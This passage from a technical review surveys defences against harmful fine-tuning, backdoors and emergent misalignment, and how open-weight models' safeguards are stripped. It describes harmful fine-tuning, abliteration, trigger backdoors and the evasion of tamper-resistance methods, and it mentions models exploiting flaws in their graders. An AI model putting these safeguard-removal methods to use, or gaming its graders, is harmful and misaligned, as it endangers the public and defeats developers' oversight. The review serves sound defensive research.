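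*Antibody* reports a larger benefit on Llama-2-7B, where Lisa cut the average rate from 33.6% to 15.3%. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, Lisa did better than ordinary training when 30% of the data was harmful. But when all the data was harmless, models trained with Lisa answered up to 39% of harmful requests, compared with 12% to 25% after ordinary training. This matters to providers because nearly all their customers upload harmless data.

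### Limiting how far the model may move

Another approach, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used against forgetting, penalises the model for departing from the safe one. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

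$L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the customer's examples, and $\theta_0$ is the set of weights of the safe starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' predictions differ and is zero when they agree. With LoRA, the provider can get the safe model's predictions by switching off the adapter instead of keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

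The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two goals. At zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high value the customer gets back almost the original model. A toy example with a single number $w$ shows what happens in between. Let the safe model be at $w = 0$ and the best model for the task at $w = 1$, with a task loss of $(w-1)^2$ and a penalty of $w^2$. The total is lowest at

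$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

A $\lambda$ of 0.1 lets the model go 91% of the way to the customer's goal, a $\lambda$ of 1 lets it go halfway, and a $\lambda$ of 10 lets it go 9%. The penalty applies equally to changes the customer wants and changes that damage refusals, so a customer whose task needs very different behaviour loses the most. Kaczér and colleagues found, for example, that the penalty made a synthetic arithmetic task much harder to learn.

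More selective limits are meant to avoid this cost. One, which Qi and colleagues had used to test whether safety training is shallow, constrains only the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested it when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data about database queries. The harmful-response rate was 3.3%, compared with 15.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the task score fell by less than one point.

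SaLoRA keeps a LoRA adapter's changes away from the directions in weight space that matter most for safety. It is a reasonable precaution against accidental damage but a weak defence against an attacker. Li and colleagues found that it preserved refusals well when the training data was harmless, though ordinary LoRA did little damage in that case. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, SaLoRA lowered the harmful-response rate only from 96% to 84% on a Llama model and from 94% to 88% on a Qwen model.

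*Surgery* keeps the form of the objective but changes the penalty to target attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which other tokens to draw on. Many heads concentrate on one token, usually the first, and the method penalises those that do so more for harmful answers than for refusals. In the developers' own tests, its harmful-response rate averaged 5.5 percentage points lower than Lisa's and 9.4 points lower than that of the first-token constraint.

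### Weakening the influence of harmful examples

*Antibody*, published in March 2026, combines hardening before fine-tuning with a change to the fine-tuning itself. The first stage closely resembles Booster, except that the strength of the penalty adjusts at each step. In the second stage, the model's own judgement decides how much it learns from each example. For a request $u_i$ with target answer $a_i$, the method calculates a score and turns it into a weight:

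$$r_i = \log \frac{p(a_i \mid u_i)}{p(\text{refusal} \mid u_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over the examples in the same batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A safe model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low score. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2, a $\tau$ of 1 would give the first 98% of the weight and the second 2%.

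The weighting could fail if the model became less safe during training, because harmful examples would gain weight. The first stage therefore also trains the model to keep preferring refusals after a simulated harmful update. On a mathematics dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful, the harmful-response rate was 23.9% with no defence, 13.0% with the Booster-like hardening, 4.4% with the weighting added, and 1.2% with all three parts.

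The table gives the rates for Llama-2-7B on four tasks, again with 20% harmful data. All of these results, including those for the rival methods, come from *Antibody*'s own tests.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% | 39.5% |
| Vaccine | 44.2% | 39.7% | 23.6% | 55.9% |
| Booster | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 36.9% |
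| Lisa | 22.9% | 20.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| *Antibody* | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 24.2% |

Vaccine made the model less safe than no defence on three of the four tasks. *Antibody* did very well on the three narrow tasks, but Lisa did better on general instructions, with almost the same score on the customer's task. The general-instructions figures are less certain because they come from a single run. They still matter because harmful requests look more like general instructions than like film reviews, which may make the narrow tasks unusually easy for a method that separates harmful examples from benign ones.

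The weighting can suppress only examples that the model would rather refuse, so it would miss a harmful dataset whose examples each look harmless.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also restore refusals. Ten safety examples were enough in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, and Zhang and colleagues needed only one. They fine-tuned several chat models until they lost their refusals, then trained them briefly on a single example of a refusal, which an algorithm chose from 256 candidates. The table shows the harmful-response rate before and after the repair.

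| Earlier fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 92.7% → 0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |

The models kept what they had learned about the customer's task, with scores falling by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which requires at least ten examples. Harmless fine-tuning had raised the model's harmful-response rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to 0%. In one test, the attacker anticipated the repair and trained the model to answer the question used in it, but this did not help.

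Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the gradients that refusals produce, which lie mostly along a few directions in weight space. The gradient from one general refusal overlaps strongly with the average over all 256. The choice of example still mattered. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general refusal reduced the rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

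After the repair, all three models in the table refused more harmful requests than they had before any fine-tuning. The repair may have made them more cautious in general, as extra safety examples did in the 2023 experiments. The study tested the models on harmful requests, customers' tasks and general ability, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A provider would have to test those before using this repair on every customer's model.

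Independent results on backdoors are much less encouraging. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that removed refusals whenever a request contained a long literary quotation, then trained the models on 50 refusals. After this training, a Qwen chat model's harmful-response rate with the trigger present fell from 56% to 6%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rose from 82% to 88%. The two studies used different backdoors, models and repair data, so their results do not contradict each other.

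### Preventing emergent misalignment

Refusal examples are poorly suited to preventing emergent misalignment, because a misaligned model may still refuse harmful requests. Two methods address the problem by inducing the bad behaviour from outside the weights during training, so that the weights are less likely to change to produce it.

Preventive steering changes a model's internal activity during fine-tuning to reduce how much the training data pushes the model towards malicious behaviour. Researchers first have a model answer the same questions once as a malicious assistant and once as a helpful one. The average difference in activity gives a direction $e$ towards malicious behaviour. During fine-tuning, they replace the activity $h$ at one layer with $h + \alpha e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The steered model already leans towards bad answers, so bad answers in the training data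 produce smaller errors and less pressure to change the weights in that direction. They remove the steering before anyone uses the model.

In inoculation prompting, the system prompt used during training explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, and the developer removes that request afterwards. If a model is told to write insecure code during training, the training has less effect on how it behaves when nobody asks for such code. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in production-scale reinforcement learning, where models had learned to exploit flaws in their graders. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%.

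*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained with this method still very occasionally gave misaligned answers, and suggests that they may have learned to misbehave only in a particular context. Riché and colleagues confirmed that this can create accidental backdoors. The misbehaviour returned when prompts shared keywords with the training prompt, copied its structure, or told the model *not* to behave that way. An ordinary safety instruction from a customer could therefore act as a trigger.

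The method also needs a model that will follow the prompt. It failed to suppress hate speech in a safety-trained model because that model refused to produce any when asked. Riché and colleagues propose replacing the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter learns the customer's task. Afterwards, they discard the first adapter. In nine experiments, this strongly suppressed unwanted traits and created fewer accidental backdoors, but it also weakened some of the traits they wanted to keep. The results were too uncertain to show how much better this approach was than the alternatives.

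Kaczér and colleagues, who had not developed either steering or inoculation, tested both:

- **Steering** prevented emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all.
- **Inoculation prompting** worked well in a model with 32 billion weights and less well in one with 7 billion.
- **The penalty on changed predictions** prevented emergent misalignment, but at the cost to learning described above. They also cite work in which the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty.
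- **Random harmless examples**, mixed into the data, helped somewhat but made some answers incoherent.

Their own method, which did best overall, chooses the harmless examples more carefully. It scores each one by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predict its answer than a safe model does:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\text{safe}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops very low errors from distorting the score. If the misaligned models' average error on an answer is 3.0 and the safe model's is 1.0, the score is about 2. If the errors are 1.1 and 1.0, it is about 0.1, and the example would do little to discourage the misaligned character. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they led to incoherent answers to ordinary questions.

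Riché and colleagues ranked the penalty on changed predictions last among the methods they compared. Their result probably differs from that of Kaczér and colleagues because the two teams used the penalty for different purposes. Riché and colleagues wanted the model to carry one trait into new situations but not another, and a penalty that restrains all change limits both traits. They also applied it to unrelated neutral text, while Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the customer's data.

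### Attacks from another stage

Developers usually test a defence against the attack it was built for. In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from other stages, using models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Two of the defences, Antidote and Safe LoRA, repair a model after fine-tuning. Antidote deletes weights that seem to contribute to harmful answers, and Safe LoRA moves an adapter's changes closer to the direction of safety training.

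| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted during fine-tuning | Antidote, afterwards | Reduced the trigger's success on one model of five (84% → 44%) |
| Backdoor planted during fine-tuning | Safe LoRA, afterwards | Reduced it on four models of five, by 8 to 26 points |
| Backdoor planted during fine-tuning | A detector of triggered inputs | Caught at most 2% at a 5% false positive rate |
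| Backdoor in a shared adapter | Safe LoRA, before merging | Reduced it by at most 4 points; 87% to 93% remained |
| Backdoor in the layer that turns tokens into numbers | Vaccine and two other hardening methods, beforehand | The trigger still worked 98% to 100% of the time |

The wrong defence could also make a model less safe. On a Llama model that had never had safety training, Antidote raised the trigger's success rate from 64% to 98%, and the rate of harmful responses without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Li and colleagues think the method deleted weights needed for normal behaviour, and they recommend checking how safe a model is before trying to repair it.

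Vaccine failed against the last attack in the table because it prepares a model for harmful updates to its middle layers, while that attack changes the input layer directly. Safe LoRA looks for changes that oppose safety training. It failed against the shared adapter, whose backdoor was in a part of the network where, the researchers suggest, safety training leaves little trace.

Customers of a hosted service who can only upload data cannot edit the input layer, so that attack mainly threatens people who download finished models. The experiments used few test requests (50 in those with Antidote and Safe LoRA on the first backdoor), and three of the five models had no safety training to restore. In the adapter experiment, the Llama model had refused almost nothing even before the attack, so only the Qwen results are much use for judging the defence.

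Li and colleagues recommend combining defences from several stages, but their cross-stage experiments tested each defence separately. The experiments therefore do not show whether a combination would stop the attacks that got past the individual defences, or whether one defence would interfere with another.

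## Open-weight models and resistance to fine-tuning

Hosted services can use protective training methods because the provider controls every training run. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them on unchecked data and run the result on their own computers. No provider can reject the data, repair the finished model or watch how people use it. The developer can rely only on defences built into the weights before release (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *TAMPERBENCH*).

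Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would have stayed in use.

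Only one person needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because others can download the altered copy. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* counts 7,000 open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Some researchers conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much data, computing power and skill an attacker needs, and how much of the model's ability survives the attack.

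### Training against simulated attacks

One way to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning is to attack the model during safety training. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a much-tested example, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. At each step, TAR fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data and measures whether the copy is still more likely to refuse than to give harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer.

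Let $\theta$ be the weights the developer will release, $a$ a simulated attack from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ the weights after that attack. In slightly simplified notation from Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[L_{\text{safe}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

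The first term is the average safety error after an attack. The second keeps the model useful. It adds the model's error on harmless text to the squared distance between its internal activity and that of the original model:

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta) + \lVert h_{\theta} - h_{\theta_0} \rVert^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness counts against safety.

Training lowers the average over the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, but a real attacker can try many attacks, including ones outside $\mathcal{A}$, and keep the one that works best. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests after every simulated attack, but 90% after an attack the developer did not think of. That attack adds nothing to the training error. Even if it made up 1% of the simulated attacks, the average would rise only from 5% to 5.85%.

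Simulated attacks are also short, because each one requires many extra weight updates for a single update to the model being protected. When Kuo and colleagues trained models with TAR, each simulated attack lasted 4 to 16 steps, while a real attacker can train for thousands.

Other methods let the harmful training succeed but try to make it ruin the model. SEAM (2026) trains the model so that the gradients of its error on harmful answers and on ordinary tasks point in opposing directions. A small harmful update then makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, the reverse of the overlap that lets some harmless examples damage refusals. This holds only for small steps from the released weights, because both gradients change as the weights move. The attacker may also choose a method that does not follow the harmful gradient at all.

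*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviewed fifteen defences, including TAR, SEAM, Vaccine and Booster, and found that all of them rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model against changes to its weights or activations up to a certain size, and some against a short simulated attack. Others disrupt the model's current representation of harmful content, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behaviour. The developer has to choose the defence before release, but the attacker can study the released weights before deciding how to train. Nothing forces the attacker to stay within the defence's assumptions.

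### How well the defences last

Developers of models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of it. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked these models, the most resistant one withstood only several hundred steps.

A 2024 study by Qi, Wei and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, helps to explain the difference. It re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a method that pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, small changes to the original tests, such as a different random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or dataset, overturned their conclusions. An attacker could make any of these changes without inventing anything, and would probably try several if the first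 run failed.

Hossain and colleagues studied this kind of variation systematically in TamperBench, which grew out of the SafeTuneBed toolkit. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. Some attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless data, and one altered its internal activity directly. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

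The researchers then took the most harmful result for each pair, as scored by StrongREJECT from 0 to 1. To avoid counting attacks that made a model comply with harmful requests but also made it incompetent, they excluded any that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, by more than 10% of its original value.

At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had hardened, one of them with TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights those teams had published, so errors in reimplementing the defences cannot explain the failures. The most damaging attacks were usually the jailbreak-tuning methods that Murphy and colleagues had studied in 2025. Ordinary post-training had opposite effects on tamper resistance in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

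Choosing the highest of 360 scores per model exaggerates the danger a little, because some trials score high by chance, but it is still the right measure for an attacker who can run many trials and keep the best model. The 10% limit on lost ability matters more, since a looser limit of 20% produced higher harmfulness scores, especially in two small Qwen models. That limit also depends on a single exam. When a model lost at least 10% on the exam, its scores on four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, so the exam is a good but imperfect measure of general ability.

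Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker changes only the length of training. They applied six defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Each run went through the data three times, and they measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during each run.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defences delayed the damage but did not prevent it, and all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

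One exception was VAA, which trains refusals under small changes to the weights and kept harmfulness low in the chat model Zephyr-7B-β at every measurement. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which is what the self-destructing methods aim for. The researchers used a plain attack that they had not adapted to any defence. An attacker who saw VAA working on Zephyr could try something else, so the result shows resistance to this attack only.

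Despite these results, defences that cause delay still have a use, because someone who fine-tunes a model briefly for an ordinary purpose may never reach the point where the protection fails. A determined attacker will keep training until it does, and Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Removing refusals by editing the weights

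An attacker who has the weights can weaken a chat model's refusals without training it. Earlier research found that these refusals depend largely on one direction in the model's internal activity, and an attacker can edit the weights to remove that direction, a technique known as abliteration. Abliteration requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers, so a defence that makes harmful training slow or destructive may not affect it.

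Kuo and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both the original model and versions trained with SEAM or TAR. They tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of the edited models answered it. This makes the attack look stronger than it would be with a single edited model, so they also measured the best single edit, chosen on a separate set of requests. The table gives the harmful-response rates, with both figures where two of the paper's tables disagree.

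| Defence | Test | Before editing | Best single edit | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BeaverTails | 13% | not reported | 85% |
| None | AdvBench | 5% | not reported | 97% |
| None | HarmBench | 7% | not reported | 97% |
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
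| TAR | HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

SEAM gave little protection against an attacker who could try several edits. TAR did much better. On BeaverTails, a single edit hardly changed its harmful-response rate, and the full search reached only 26%. But the TAR model already answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, four times as many as the original model. Its HarmBench result after the full search is too uncertain to use, because a rate of 33% would mean that TAR almost stopped the attack, while 77% would mean that it failed. Kuo and colleagues also found that the safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

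One proposed defense adds the kind of edit this attack uses to the attacks simulated in training, which lowered the attack's success by 10% to 20%. It is a useful addition to TAR or SEAM, but it shares their weakness, because the developer has to know which attack to include.

A security incident in November 2026 shows how completely such an edit can remove refusals from a current model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes how an intruder replaced a model the company hosted for customers. For about 53 hours, the service ran an already publicly available copy of the model with its refusals edited out. The company later tested both versions.

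| Test | Refusals, original model | Refusals, edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The edited copy did as well as the original on a test of graduate-level science questions and another of software tool use. The DeepSeek model was released without tamper-resistant training, so the incident is not evidence about whether such training works.

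### PATCHER

Short simulated attacks prepare a model badly for long real ones, so a natural remedy is to simulate longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduced PATCHER, which makes this practical by using each simulated attack many times.

It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model on safe answers with that change added:

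$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe when it has not been attacked. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. After a number of updates, PATCHER simulates a new attack and replaces $\delta$. If an attack takes 200 steps and is reused for 100 updates, this averages two attack steps per update. Simulating the whole attack afresh for every update would take 200 steps each time.

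Reusing $\delta$ introduces an error, because the same attack would change a slightly different model in a slightly different way. The paper shows that this error is small if the learning rate is low and the developer does not reuse $\delta$ for too long. The length of the attack matters more. If the developer simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the attacker takes $T_{\text{test}}$, the relative error $\sigma$ in the direction of each protective update is at most about

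$$\sigma \lesssim \eta\,\big(M_{-}\,T_{\text{test}} + M_{+}\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients change, and $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient is relative to the defender's. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which is the argument for PATCHER. The first term does not depend on the length of the simulated attack, but it grows with the length of the real one. If $\eta M_-$ is 0.001, the first term is 0.1 for an attack of 100 steps and 2 for one of 2,000. An error above 1 means the update may no longer improve safety, so the guarantee fails for a long enough attack, however long the developer trains. The calculation also assumes that the developer has the attacker's exact data and learning rate.

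The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and an attacker who could change all of them. In the table, the first figure is the harmful-response rate after the attack for a model with ordinary safety training, and the second is the rate for a model trained with PATCHER.

| Attacker's dataset | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% / 18.2% | 38.8% / 18.1% | 58.6% / 26.5% |
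| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% / 37.1% | 29.8% / 18.8% | 66.6% / 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% / 71.4% | 25.2% / 15.7% | 71.1% / 57.3% |

PATCHER had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. The reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% against the second-best method in its abstract come from the first row alone. In that row, the second-best method was ordinary safety training, and Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse. With the Toxic-DPO data, the reduction on AdvBench was only about 6%, and the model still answered 71.4% of the requests. How much PATCHER helps therefore depends heavily on which data the attacker chooses.

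PATCHER's results also come from its own developers, and earlier defences looked strong at the same stage. The experiments by Zloczower and Kuo and their colleagues did not test PATCHER, which came out a month later. Their objections still apply to it in principle, because an attacker can train for longer than the simulation did, and because PATCHER trains the model to refuse without removing the model's underlying knowledge.

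### Removing the knowledge instead

If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, or keep it out of the training data.

Unlearning usually trains the model to give useless answers on the dangerous subject while preserving its other abilities. This can produce very low scores on tests of the subject, but the knowledge often remains in the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, as did editing the weights. Unrelated examples cannot have retaught the subject, so the methods must have hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

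Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently reversed the best unlearning and safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The few methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One reason may be that a model stores knowledge of a dangerous subject in much the same weights as knowledge of related harmless ones, which would make it hard to delete one without the other.

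In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text on dual-use biology from the pre-training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes far more work than restoring a suppressed ability. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which could matter to a biologist using the model.

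The main gap in data filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant text in the prompt, the model trained on filtered data could answer questions about biological threats. The developer of a hosted model could watch for such prompts or make the model refuse them, but a user of an open-weight model can remove both protections. The team found that some unlearning methods stopped the model from using supplied text, but fine-tuning undid this effect.

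Current AI agents can search the web, which makes this gap more serious. It is still uncertain how far searching makes up for missing knowledge in a long, difficult task. Human experts search better than beginners because they know what to look for and can recognise a wrong answer, and models with more knowledge of a subject may also search better for the same reasons. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

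Filtering has worked best when developers removed a whole scientific field, and much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or for very narrow topics. Computer security is especially hard to filter because attacking a system and defending it require largely the same knowledge. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that biology is more promising, since much of the relevant knowledge is specific experimental findings that a model cannot easily deduce. The company, which runs the Tinker fine-tuning service, adds that a sufficiently capable model might still deduce them.

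Mistakes in filtering are harder to correct than mistakes in later training, because developers may discover that a filter missed something only after a long and expensive training run, and would then have to start again. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss proved ineffective, as Casper and colleagues note, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not enough to show that the model lacks the knowledge.

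An attacker with a good collection of dangerous documents could also fine-tune a model on them even if its pretraining data was filtered. If thousands of fine-tuning steps cost only tens of dollars, the obstacle is obtaining the documents, and nobody knows how hard that is. Filtering is probably most effective against people who have neither the documents nor the expertise to find them.

### Testing the worst case before release

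No known defence reliably withstands fine-tuning, so a developer can assume that someone will remove a model's defences, and can test what the model could do without them. Most open-weight developers have instead reported only how often the released model refuses harmful requests.

OpenAI ran the more demanding test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that an attacker might aim to get past the model's refusals or to train it directly for harmful work. They call the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For computer security, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a practice system.

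Web access makes this a more realistic test of biological risk than a closed-book exam, because the model can look up what it doesn't know. The test also measures how much the model can help, which refusal tests don't measure.

According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of biological and cybersecurity capability, at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

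Comparing a model with existing ones measures its marginal risk, the danger that its release adds to what is already available. This is a sensible basis for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. But each release raises the baseline, so a series of models could each add a little danger and pass the test while the total grew a great deal. Tse and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

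A worst-case test can also underestimate what attackers could achieve, because it shows only how far one team got with the methods, data and time it had. Later attackers may have better training methods and tools, and they can work on the same weights for years. OpenAI's team had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match in 2025, so its result is more reassuring than one from a quick test, but it reflects only what was possible then.

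Casper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in March 2026 and as a preprint in August, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has now reported such tests for Inkling, a large open-weight model released in July 2026, which has about a trillion weights according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Before the release, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. It found that they would give an attacker no more help than existing open-weight models did.

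Inkling is only a partial counterexample. Thinking Machines says it is not among the most capable models, so the statement about frontier models may still be strictly true. The test was also less demanding than OpenAI's, because the company describes training the models to comply, not to become better at dangerous work. Its account includes no scores, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Still, the test shows that a developer other than OpenAI can run such a test on a very large model.

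In a November 2026 framework written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends giving auditors full access to the weights, because testing only a model's answers cannot reveal what it could do once modified.

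DeepSeek, one of the leading open-weight developers, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that for every model the company plans to open, it will run tests without the safeguards of its online service. This is more realistic than testing with the filters running, but a model can pass because of refusals that an attacker could remove. Liu does not mention tests on deliberately fine-tuned versions.

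The policy sorts models into three levels. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area can be released after ordinary safety tests. One that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin below its limits for unacceptable risk. The protection this gives will depend on whether DeepSeek measures that margin on the model as released or on the most dangerous version someone could make from it.

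## Access controls, provenance checks and legal duties

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who may fine-tune the model and who may deploy the result. These controls are most effective against malicious strangers and least effective against a trusted customer who weakens a model by accident.

### Separate permissions to train and to deploy

Microsoft lets an organisation assign the training and the release of a fine-tuned model to different people. On Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, someone with the Foundry User role can train a model but cannot deploy it (make it available to applications and their users). Deployment needs a more powerful role, such as Foundry Owner, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. This lets many developers experiment while a few people decide what to deploy, and those few can ask for safety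 results first. If a customer pauses a fine-tuning job, Microsoft runs its safety evaluations before the customer can deploy the partly trained model.

An organisation can easily lose this separation. The roles apply only to people who sign in through Microsoft's identity system, and Microsoft warns that an access key gives full access without role restrictions. In Microsoft's sample set-up, managers who can deploy models cannot build in a project, but they can assign themselves the role that allows it. An Owner can also switch on automatic deployment, which puts a model into service as soon as training succeeds, without anyone in the organisation looking at it.

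Administrators can create a custom role that blocks fine-tuning for chosen users. The older version of Microsoft's platform had a role that let users train and deploy fine-tuned models but not create their own content filters. Someone in that role who had weakened a model's refusals therefore could not also loosen its content filter.

Microsoft restricts access to its more capable models too. Its list of supported models shows GPT-5 in private preview, although the company has elsewhere described the same option as generally available with restricted access. Either way, customers cannot start just by signing up.

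A minimum dataset size is much less useful as a safeguard, because ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. Microsoft's service requires at least ten examples and advises customers that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of teaching a new task but not of removing refusals.

### Vetting customers

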